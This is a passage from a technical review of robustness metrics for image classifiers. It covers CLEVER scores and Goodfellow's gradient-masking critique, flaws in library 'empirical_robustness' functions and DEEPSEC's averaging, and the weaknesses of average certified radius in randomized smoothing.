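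$$G(y) = \exp\Big\{-\Big(\frac{a-y}{b}\Big)^{s}\Big\} \quad \text{for } y < a$$

and 1 for larger $y$. The location parameter $a$ is the upper limit, while $b$ sets the spread and $s$ the shape.

### An estimate of a lower bound

The bound is guaranteed only if $L_j$ is the true constant. If the fitted value is too low, the score can exceed the true distance, and this error can't be detected from the calculation itself.

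The fit also misses steep regions that contain no sampled points. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. Weng and colleagues used a radius of 5, so almost every point they sampled is about 5 away from the image, but on ImageNet an attack typically found adversarial examples within 0.7. The samples therefore include hardly any gradients from the region an attacker would cross.

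Weng and colleagues tested whether the maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution, and could not reject this for 93% to 100% of the images, depending on the network and target. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the test checks the overall shape of the sampled maxima rather than the upper limit, and it rejects too rarely when the distribution's parameters were fitted to the same data.

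The CLEVER paper proves that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values. With large enough batches, the maximum of every batch would then equal the largest of these values, so in theory the maxima would have no smooth limiting distribution. But there are so many possible values that approximating the maxima with a smooth distribution may still work in practice.

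Weng and colleagues themselves state in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that CLEVER is not a certified lower bound. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this as a soundness problem.

### The original experiments

Weng and colleagues computed CLEVER scores for 11 networks and compared them with the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack. They used 500 test images for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and 100 for each ImageNet network, skipping images the network misclassified. The table gives mean L2 values for the small networks, with the second most likely class as the target. A bounded ReLU is a ReLU with a ceiling on its output, proposed as a defence.

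| Network | MNIST, attack | MNIST, CLEVER | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-10, CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1.128 | 1.383 | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| Seven layers | 1.504 | 0.987 | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| Seven layers, distilled | 1.542 | 1.330 | 0.296 | 0.220 |
| Seven layers, bounded ReLU | 1.404 | 1.583 | 0.152 | 0.052 |

On three of these eight networks, the mean score is higher than the mean distance the attack found. The attack's distances are upper bounds on the minimal distance, so the scores must be too high on at least some images.

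CLEVER worked well for distillation, however, because larger logits cancel out in the division. Distillation raised the score by 35% on MNIST and 79% on CIFAR-10, and raised the attack distances by 3% and 57%, respectively. On MNIST, the bounded ReLU raised the score by 60% but slightly reduced the attack distance.

For ImageNet, the results with a randomly chosen target class were as follows.

| Network | Mean attack distance (L2) | Mean CLEVER score | Images with a score above the attack distance |
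|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |

The averages are similar, which is impressive for a method that never searches for an adversarial example. But the two columns rank the networks in opposite orders. The attack distances are within 9% of each other, while ResNet-50's score is about a third lower than those of the other two networks. Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap between score and attack distance may mean that a better attack exists. The gap may also mean that the bound is loose.

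On these three networks, no score in the L-infinity norm exceeded an attack distance, but with random targets the mean scores were only a fifth or a sixth of the best attack's distances.

A batch took 2.9 seconds on MobileNet and 8.9 on Inception-v3, so 500 batches take 24 to 74 minutes for one image and one target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

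### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that the score fails for the same reason that attacks do. His example puts a staircase function in front of an undefended network. The function rounds each input value up to the next of $c$ levels per unit, for example 255:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil c\,x \rceil}{c}$$

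The rounding barely alters an image, so the network is about as easy to fool as before. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, and random points almost never land exactly on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero.

With this rounding in front of the linear classifier, the gap at (2, 1) is still 10 and the distance to the boundary is still about 2. CLEVER would estimate $L_j$ as zero, so the quotient would be infinite and the cap would set the score to 5, the radius of the ball.

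A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theorem does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a narrow ramp. If the ramps take up a billionth of each step, they are a billion times steeper than the original slope, so the true $L_j$ is 5 billion and the valid bound is $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The theorem holds for this function, but there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of CLEVER's 512,000 samples lands on a ramp, so the score would almost certainly still be 5, which is useless as an estimate of the bound.

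Goodfellow added that computers round every number, so at a small enough scale every function they compute is either constant or changes in steps. Gradients can vanish this way unintentionally, for example when a unit saturates. As he put it, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound," and a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

### The reply

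Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for designers, who know how their own network works. A designer who knows about a staircase can compute gradients as if it were absent, as Athalye and colleagues did to break defences. Weng and colleagues also argued that sampling many random points around an image probably avoids gradient masking confined to a small region.

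Weng and colleagues tested the substitution on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two transformations that block gradients. One was a coarse staircase function that reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other was JPEG compression. With the substitution, the scores were 19% to 28% lower than for the network without a transformation. The transformations had therefore not inflated the score, and Weng and colleagues concluded that their results resolved Goodfellow's concerns.

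That claim is too strong. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates when its user knows what is hiding the gradient and can remove it. The experiment confirms this for two transformations, but it does not help a user who is unaware of the problem. Goodfellow showed that a high score cannot prove robustness, but his example was artificial, and he did not measure how often real networks behave this way.

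*On Extensions of CLEVER* also introduces a second-order score for networks with smooth activation functions. It uses the gradient at the image itself and samples the ball only for the largest curvature $a$, meaning the fastest rate at which the gradient changes. If $b$ is the gradient norm at the image and $\gamma$ is the logit gap, the bound is

$$\frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\gamma}}{a}$$

In the curved example, $b$ is 3.16, $\gamma$ is 2 and the curvature is 1 everywhere, so the bound is 0.58, which is closer to the true distance of 0.662 than the original formula's 0.54. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was higher than the original score for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was random. The second-order score is still an estimate, because $a$ comes from sampling.

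### Later comparisons with attacks

Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, checked the score more thoroughly. They used three CIFAR-10 networks of similar design, one with ordinary training, one with extra training on randomly altered and noisy images, and one with adversarial training. For each of 500 images, they ran two attacks, kept the smaller perturbation and compared its size with the CLEVER score. They computed the score with the original 500 batches of 1,024 samples but set the ball's radius to the largest distance the attacks found.

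| Training and norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | Scores above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Random alterations, L2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Random alterations, L-infinity | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |

In L2, about one in six or seven of the supposed lower bounds was larger than a perturbation that fooled the network. The true error rates may be higher, since a better attack would find smaller perturbations, and more of the scores would exceed them. With only five batches of five samples, the rate in L2 rose to 36% or 37%.

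The mean L2 scores put the three networks in the right order but understate the differences between them. Adversarial training multiplied the mean attack distance by 12 and the mean score by only 4.5.

The 54% is the most worrying figure. Siedel and colleagues suggest that training on random noise makes a network less sensitive at random points like those CLEVER samples, but not equally smooth in the directions an attacker would choose. A developer who trains with noise and then evaluates with CLEVER may therefore get a score that is too high. They also found scores that were far too low. In L1, the ordinary network had a mean score of 0.18 and a mean attack distance of 3.66.

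Another way to check CLEVER is to compare its estimate of the Lipschitz constant with a proven value. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports an average error of about −1%, which would overstate the distance only slightly. But for one network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER estimated the constant at about 127 in one training epoch and below 4 in every other. The proven value confirmed that 127 was wrong. This error would make the network appear much less robust than it was.

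*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, still presents CLEVER as the method based on extreme value theory.

### Ranking images by the logit gap alone

CLEVER uses nearly all its computing time to estimate how steeply the logit gap changes around each image. If the steepness were about the same for every image, one could skip that step and rank images by their logit gap. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo et al., 2024) found that this works for most adversarially trained networks.

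They call a network margin-consistent if, for any two images, the one with the larger gap between its top two logits is also farther from the decision boundary. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation limit, some threshold on the gap separates the vulnerable images from the rest.

To test real networks, they measured distances on 10,000 test images with the FAB attack and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. On 30 of 32 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, the L-infinity correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the rankings agreed on roughly 84% to 93% of pairs.

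The other two networks, both trained with methods that aim directly at increasing the distance to the boundary, had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43. Two networks are too few to show that the methods caused the low correlations, but a developer who optimises for distance should check the correlation before relying on the gap.

A deployed system can use the gap as a quick warning, since computing it requires only a normal forward pass. At an L-infinity limit of 8/255, a threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged 12% to 33% of the other images on the 30 consistent networks, and about 83% on the two exceptions. Training a small extra network to predict distance from the classifier's internal features raised the correlations for the two exceptions to 0.57 and 0.62.

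Ngnawé and colleagues also used the gap to evaluate robustness with less computation. They attacked 500 random images to set a threshold, then estimated robust accuracy on the full test set from the logits. The estimates were close for the consistent networks but poor for the two exceptions.

It is less clear why the gap tracks distance. A low Lipschitz constant prevents an image near the boundary from having a large gap, but an image far away can still have a small one, so the low constant alone does not explain the relationship. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the layers before the logits roughly preserve distances, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. Their measurements fit this explanation but do not prove it.

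Each network needs its own threshold because the scale of the logits varies. The value that caught 95% of vulnerable images was 1.42 on one network and 11.04 on another. Setting the threshold requires an attack that works, so any errors in the measured distances also affect the method.

The correlations also apply only to ordinary test images. The adversarial examples that FAB found had very small gaps and would have triggered the warning, but FAB looks for points right at the boundary. An attacker who accepts a somewhat larger change could push the image further into the wrong class, where the gap may be large again.

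## Software that reports zero for a model no attack has fooled

Many developers use a library function to run the attacks and average the results. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has one called `empirical_robustness`, and so does an open-source library from the company Holistic AI. Both libraries cite the DeepFool paper for it and use the same formula:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \frac{\|x_i^{\text{adv}} - x_i\|_p}{\|x_i\|_p}$$

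Here $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked version of input $x_i$, $p$ is the chosen norm, and $I$ is the set of inputs whose predicted class the attack changed. The function divides the size of each perturbation by the size of its input and averages these ratios over the successful attacks only.

The DeepFool paper averaged the same ratio over all the test images. DeepFool normally runs until the prediction changes, so averaging only over successful attacks makes little difference with that method. But the toolbox lets the user choose an attack by name and set its parameters. An attack with a limit on perturbation size or number of steps may fail on some inputs, and the function leaves those inputs out of the average.

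There is a reasonable case for leaving failed attacks out of the average, since they find no distance to the boundary. The original evaluation of defensive distillation recorded failures at or near the 112-pixel limit, which probably inflated its average.

### The value for an unbroken model

If the attack fails on every input, $I$ is empty and the formula divides zero by zero. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.metrics.classification._binary_classification* returns 0.0 in this case. Its manual, *Metrics*, says that a value of 0 means the predictions were the same before and after the attack, and that a higher score means the model is harder to fool.

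A model that withstood every attack therefore gets the lowest possible score. If an attack fools a model on one image in a thousand, with a perturbation of relative size 0.3, the score is 0.3. If the developer fixes that weakness, the score drops to 0. A script that ranks models by this score would put the model that no attack fooled last. It would be safer for the software to return "not a number", because that would force the user to look at what happened.

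A zero is also ambiguous. The model may be robust, or the attack may have failed because of a bug or masked gradients.

The online manual of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox does not specify what the toolbox's function returns when no attack succeeds. It describes the calculation as equivalent to finding the minimal perturbation needed for a successful attack. This is true only if the chosen attack finds minimal perturbations and succeeds on every input.

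Holistic AI's code includes a small example with two inputs, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). The attack raises every value by 10%, which changes the prediction for the first input but not for the second. The score is 0.1, the same as if both predictions had changed.

Three other details of the code affect the result:

- It compares the new prediction with the old one and ignores the true label, so an attack that accidentally corrects a mistake counts as a success.
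- It accepts only integers for the norm. Python stores infinity as a floating-point number, so the function rejects L-infinity, the norm that many attacks use.
- It has no check for an input made up entirely of zeros, such as a black image. If the attack succeeds on one, the function divides by zero and the whole average becomes infinite.

### How leaving out failures reverses a ranking

Suppose an attack always finds the smallest change that fools a model, if one exists up to a relative size of 0.10. It fools model A on all ten test inputs at a size of 0.05, so A scores 0.05. It fools model B on only two inputs, at a size of 0.02, and no change up to 0.10 fools B on the other eight. B scores 0.02 and appears less robust than A.

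The eight inputs the function leaves out are at distances greater than 0.10, so B's true average is more than (2 × 0.02 + 8 × 0.10) / 10 = 0.084, which is more than four times the value the function reports.

An improvement to a model can lower its score in the same way. Suppose that before B's developer added a defence, the attack had fooled B on the eight resistant inputs at 0.08. The score would then have been 0.068. After the defence was added, the attack could no longer fool B on those inputs within its limit, so they dropped out of the average and the score fell to 0.02.

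A stronger attack can also raise the score, whereas it can only lower an average taken over a complete set of distances. If the limit were 0.20 and the attack fooled B's eight remaining inputs at 0.12, B's score would rise from 0.02 to 0.10, while A's would stay at 0.05. Two scores from this function are therefore hard to compare unless the attack succeeded on all or nearly all of the inputs for both models.

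### Attacks with a fixed size

The fast gradient sign method makes the selection problem worse because the user chooses its step size ε in advance. If the prediction changes, the function records the size of the whole step, even if a much smaller step would have changed the prediction.

The linear classifier with score $3x_1 + 4x_2$ shows the effect at the input (2, 1), where the smallest harmful change has a relative L2 size of 0.89. The table lists what Holistic AI's function would return for this one input at four step sizes.

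| Step size ε | Attacked point | Prediction changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | no | 0 |
| 1.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | yes | 0.95 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | yes | 1.26 |
| 3 | (−1, −2) | yes | 1.90 |

Doubling the step from 1.5 to 3 doubles the score, although the classifier is the same. An evaluator could instead try gradually larger steps and keep the first that fools the classifier, which would give about 0.90 here.

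Changing each of an image's $d$ values by ε produces a change with an L2 size of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. For an MNIST digit and ε = 0.3, that is 8.4, or somewhat less if the program keeps pixels between 0 and 1. Without that limit, the change has the same size for every image and model. The model affects the score only by determining which images the attack fools. The rest depends on the user's choice of ε and the brightness of those images.

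### Dark and bright images

Dividing by the norm of the input makes the score the same whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, because both the change and the image grow by the same factor. It also makes the score depend on brightness. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has an L2 norm of 2.8 if every pixel is 0.1, and 22.4 if every pixel is 0.8. If each image is 1.4 from the decision boundary, the relative distance is 0.5 for the dark image and 0.0625 for the bright one. The dark image appears eight times as robust, although an attacker has to change both by the same amount.

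Reversing black and white has a similar effect. A digit with 100 white pixels on a black background has an L2 norm of 10, while the same digit in black on white has 684 white pixels and a norm of about 26. A classifier that inverts the black-on-white images before processing them has the same absolute distances as the original, but its relative score is about 2.6 times lower.

Many programs also subtract an average from each pixel value. This can bring a mid-grey image close to zero and make its relative distance very large. Relative scores are therefore comparable only when the images and preprocessing are the same. Reporting the absolute distance as well would reveal most of these effects.

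### DEEPSEC and averages over attacks

The empirical robustness function averages over inputs. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019), a platform for comparing attacks and defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, also averaged over attacks. Carlini (2019) objected in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that a defence's security depends on the most effective attack against it.

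For example, a defence might keep 90% accuracy under each of two attacks and 0% under a third. Its average is 60%, but an attacker who knows about the third attack will succeed every time. Carlini works out that a reported robustness of 60% in DEEPSEC would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time when choosing attacks at random, which no real attacker would do. The attacker first picks a norm, L-infinity half the time, L2 45% of the time and L0 5% of the time, then picks a random attack for that norm.

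The averaging also affected which defence looked best. DEEPSEC highlighted NAT as the defence with the highest average security on CIFAR-10. According to Carlini, actual attacks had shown NAT to be less accurate than PGD adversarial training under every norm. DEEPSEC's version of PGD adversarial training also used a smaller network than the method requires and trained for 20 epochs instead of 83, so averaging was probably not the only cause of the wrong ranking.

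DEEPSEC also had a selection problem much like that of the empirical robustness function. Ling and colleagues created adversarial images for an undefended network and tested the defended networks only on the images that had fooled it. One attack, LLC, takes a single step towards the class the network scores as least likely, and another, ILLC, takes several. Against PGD adversarial training, LLC appeared to succeed 39% of the time and ILLC only 16.3%. But only 134 of 1,000 LLC images had fooled the undefended network, so LLC's 39% was about 52 images, while ILLC's 16.3% was 163. LLC appeared to be the stronger attack because the calculation left out most of its failures.

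A more basic problem is that DEEPSEC reused images made for an undefended network, while an attacker with access to the defended network can attack it directly. DEEPSEC's results therefore measure only how well those images fool a defended network. Even the worst result over all its attacks would not measure the defences' robustness to a direct attack.

Carlini found errors in the attacks as well. DEEPSEC reported that the fast gradient sign method fooled its MNIST network on 30.4% of images at a step of 0.3, while his own implementation fooled the same network on 66%. When he ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Differences of a few points between attacks could therefore be chance, and DEEPSEC gave no error bars. In one comparison, attacks with a limit of 0.6 did worse than attacks with a limit of 0.2, which is one of the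 warning signs Athalye and colleagues list. A limit of 0.6 is also too large to be useful, because a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any image solid grey.

The objections to averaging are the most lasting part of the critique because they would apply even if every attack had worked correctly. In an unfinished draft, Carlini adds that a success rate means little for an attack with no limit on the size of the change, since such an attack should always succeed eventually. The meaningful result is how large a change the attack needs. This supports the average minimal perturbation as a measure, provided that the attack is unlimited and works properly.

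Carlini presented the critique as a poster at the conference where the DEEPSEC paper appeared. There seems to be no published reply. The description of the code on GitHub doesn't mention the critique, and its only update notice is about Ling and colleagues restructuring the code to make it easier to read and adapt. Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*, an entry in an index of open-source projects, dates the last change to 21 May 2019, the same month as the critique.

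### The figures that belong beside the score

Some libraries report more, including HEART, an extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* recommends judging a model's performance as a function of the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change to the input or the number of queries to the model.

A function in the code of HEART (2024) returns accuracy before the attack, accuracy after it, and the average size of the perturbation together. The user can compute accuracy after the attack over all inputs or only over those the model originally classified correctly. A model that no attack has fooled would have the same accuracy before and after, so users would not mistake it for a weak one.

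HEART averages the change the attack made to every input, including those where it failed. This avoids the selection effect, but the average then depends on what the attack returns when it fails. Some attacks return their last attempt, and others return the original image. For model B, the average would be 0.084 if the attack left its eight failures at the limit of 0.10, and 0.004 if it returned them unchanged. HEART's average equals the average distance to the boundary only if the attack always succeeds and finds the smallest change.

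Another HEART function calculates, for each class, the share of successful attacks that needed more than a given size of change. This resembles a robustness curve but again leaves out failed attacks. For model B, the share would fall to zero at 0.02, although eight of the ten inputs withstand changes five times as large. HEART can also report the number of queries made by the HopSkipJump attack, which matters when an attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers.

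A simpler solution is to report how many attacks failed. *Robustness metrics*, the manual of another testing package, lists the numbers of successful and failed attacks next to the average perturbation sizes in L0 and L2, which are calculated over the successes only. With "2 succeeded, 8 failed" beside model B's 0.02, a reader would know that the average describes a small and unusually vulnerable part of the test set.

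The table compares the two models on several figures, assuming that both classified all ten inputs correctly before the attack.

| Figure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs fooled, up to a size of 0.10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average over successful attacks | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Average with failures counted as 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.084 |
| Median distance | 0.05 | above 0.10 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.03 | 100% | 80% |
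| Robust accuracy at 0.06 | 0% | 80% |

The median is useful here because it doesn't require exact distances for the inputs on which the attack failed. The average with failures counted as 0.10 equals the area under the robustness curve up to that size. It is a lower bound on the true average as long as the attack has not missed any smaller changes. The two robust accuracies also show that B has a real weakness, since changes of 0.03 fool it on two inputs but never fool A.

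A reader also needs the accuracy before the attack, the norm, and the attack's name and settings, including its size limit. If the attack had no size limit and succeeded on every input, the average over successes is an upper bound on the average minimal perturbation.

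## Average certified radius and the classifier that always gives one answer

Attacks give an upper bound on the average distance to the decision boundary, and certified radii give a lower bound. Randomized smoothing is the usual way to obtain certified radii for networks large enough for ImageNet. Researchers often average those radii into one score, the average certified radius, but a classifier that ignores its input can do very well on it.

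### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one, called the base classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs the base classifier on every copy and returns the most frequent answer. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input value.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker has to move the input to change that answer. If the base classifier gives the majority class to a noisy copy with probability $p$, and $p$ is above one half, no change with an L2 size below

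$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

alters the smoothed classifier's answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99.

Changing the input shifts all of its noisy copies, and some may cross into another class. The proof shows that, among all base classifiers with the same $p$, the majority class loses the most copies when the classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the shift. For that classifier, a shift of length $r$ lowers the majority class's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is below $R$.

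For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary. In the example with score $3x_1 + 4x_2$, the input (2, 1) is at distance 2 from the boundary. With σ = 1, 97.7% of the noisy copies have a positive score, and the radius is $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$, which is 2. With σ = 0.5, 99.997% have a positive score, and the radius is 0.5 × 4, which is also 2.

For a neural network, nobody knows $p$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They guess the majority class from 100 noisy copies of the image, count how often that class appears in another 100,000, and compute a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. On a test set of 10,000 images, at most about ten certificates should be wrong on average. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second network to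 predict the result, estimates that certifying 50,000 images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the base network alone has no guarantee. The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was 67% accurate, and 49% of its test images were correct with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy was 44%, and 12% of the images were correct with a certified radius of at least 3. A radius of 1 covers a change of 25 to each of 100 values on the 0-to-255 scale.

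### The average and its place in the field

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, introduced the average certified radius because comparing two models is hard when their certified accuracy curves cross:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x_i)\cdot\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = y_i]$$

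Here $g$ is the smoothed classifier, and misclassified inputs count as having radius zero, so the average equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. Each radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also notes. The average is therefore a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's average minimal perturbation, apart from the small chance that some certificates are false.

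A classifier can have a higher average certified radius than another but lower certified accuracy at a particular radius. In Zhai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results with σ = 0.25, their training method, MACER, had an average of 0.556, compared with 0.538 for SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training to smoothing. But at a radius of 0.75, MACER's certified accuracy was 43% and SmoothAdv's was 47%.

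The average certified radius soon became a standard way to claim progress. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. They found 13 that proposed general smoothing methods using Cohen and colleagues' certification. Ten of these customised the model and claimed the best results to date. Eight of the ten reported the average certified radius, and seven made their claim without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

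### A classifier that ignores its input

A classifier that answers "cat" to every image gives the same answer for every noisy copy of an image, so $p$ is 1 and the formula gives an infinite radius. When $p$ is estimated from $n$ samples, the certified radius is finite, because $n$ identical answers only show, with 99.9% confidence, that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. The radius grows slowly and without limit as $n$ increases, from 1.13σ for 50 samples to 1.83σ for 200 and 3.81σ for 100,000.

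Sun and colleagues turn this into a theorem. In a test set with $K$ classes, the most common class makes up at least $1/K$ of the inputs. A classifier that always names that class is right on all of them, so its average is at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$$

where α is the permitted chance of a false certificate, here 0.001. This exceeds any chosen number $M$ once $n$ is greater than $\log\alpha / \log\Phi(MK/\sigma)$. (Their proof prints the fraction upside down, but the theorem holds.)

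On CIFAR-10, the theorem matters little in practice. The dataset has ten equally common classes, so with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples per image, the constant classifier's average certified radius is 0.38. Ordinary training on noisy images gives 0.534. To match 0.844, the highest average Sun and colleagues report at that noise level, the constant classifier would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ samples per image.

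A classifier that always gives one answer is a much bigger problem for average certified radius when one class dominates, as in fraud or intrusion detection. If 95% of the test inputs are harmless, a detector that calls everything harmless has an average radius of 3.6σ, out of a possible 3.8σ, but detects none of the harmful inputs.

Sun and colleagues also give an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always predicts the same class. The other classifies every input correctly, along with 90% of each input's noisy copies.

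| Noisy copies per input | Average, constant classifier | Average, 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice, although neither classifier changes. With 50 copies, 45 correct answers only support a lower limit of about 0.71 for $p$, so the second classifier's certified radius is less than half of its true radius of 1.28. Doubling the number of copies raises its certified radius enough to put it ahead. But that radius can never exceed 1.28, while the constant classifier's keeps growing, so the constant classifier leads from 200 copies onwards. At 100,000 copies, the average is about 1.91 for the constant classifier and 1.26 for the other. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 would be 50% for the constant classifier and 100% for the other in every row.

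### The weight on easy inputs

The same formula makes the average very sensitive to changes in $p$ on inputs the classifier already handles well. With 100,000 samples and σ = 1, raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising $p$ on another input from 0 to 0.76 would increase the average by the same amount, with all of the gain coming after $p$ passes 0.5. The radius increases by about 2.5σ per unit of probability just above 0.5 and by more than 1,000σ per unit when $p$ is close to 1.

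Going from 0.99 to 0.999 means removing nine tenths of the remaining errors, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge may not be easy, so these figures do not prove that improvement is easiest on easy inputs. The added radius also gives that input real protection. Experiments were needed to determine whether training methods had neglected hard inputs.

Sun and colleagues compared published methods with plain training on noisy images. The table shows part of their CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.5. SmoothMix and CAT-RS are two later training methods, and the last row shows a method that Sun and colleagues designed to exploit the average certified radius.

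| Training | Average radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 57.4% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6% | 55.2% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 26.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

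Every method with a better average certified radius classified fewer images correctly. These methods left more images with $p$ close to 0 and more with $p$ close to 1 than noise-only training did, and the pattern was the same on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly each image influenced the network's weights. Images with $p$ above 0.5 had less than half the influence of the others in the noise-only network, but more than four times as much in the CAT-RS network.

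However, the loss is confined to small radii. At radii of 0.5 and above, all four methods beat noise-only training, so they are an improvement against an attacker who can make changes that large. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, but they worry that a system such as a face recogniser could get a high average while persistently failing on some difficult faces, which the average would not reveal.

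### Reaching a leading average without the hard images

Sun and colleagues modified noise-only training in three ways to test whether neglecting hard images could produce a leading average certified radius. Partway through training on CIFAR-10, they discarded every image whose $p$ was below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the noise level. They then showed the network remaining images with larger certified radii more often. They also replaced random noise with noise of the same length that was more likely to cause a mistake.

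The method kept 91%, 80% and 58% of the training images at noise levels of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Its average certified radii were 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS, the best earlier method. The lead is clear at σ = 1, but there is no real lead at σ = 0.25, where three repeated runs averaged 0.561 with a standard deviation of 0.002. On ImageNet, a version without the second step achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over noise-only training.

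Discarding hard images was not enough by itself. At σ = 1, it raised the average from 0.534 to 0.665 and lowered accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%. The other two steps, without discarding any images, gave an average of 0.818 and an accuracy of 39.7%. Adding discarding to those steps raised the average to 0.844, accuracy to 42.0%, and certified accuracy at every reported radius. Most of the loss of accuracy at small radii therefore came from the reweighting and the harder noise. The experiment still shows that a developer can discard 42% of the training images and get a leading average.

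### Reporting the whole distribution

If everyone uses the same number of samples and confidence level, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, using the best noise level for each. When the number of samples varies, they recommend publishing the distribution of $p$ over the test set, measured with about 100,000 samples per input.

A reader can convert that distribution into certified accuracy for any other number of noisy copies without running the network again. Suppose a small device can process only 100 noisy copies per image, the noise level is 1, and the required confidence is 99%. A certified radius of 0.5 then requires a $p$ of at least 0.81. In the distribution for Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, 31.6% of images reach this value, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%. With unlimited samples, a $p$ of 0.69 would be enough.

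One model is better than another for every budget only if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its inputs has a $p$ at or above that threshold. Many pairs of models can't be ranked this way. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues' model had the highest average of the seven they compared, but it was the worst for values of $p$ below 0.75.

### Distances found by attacks

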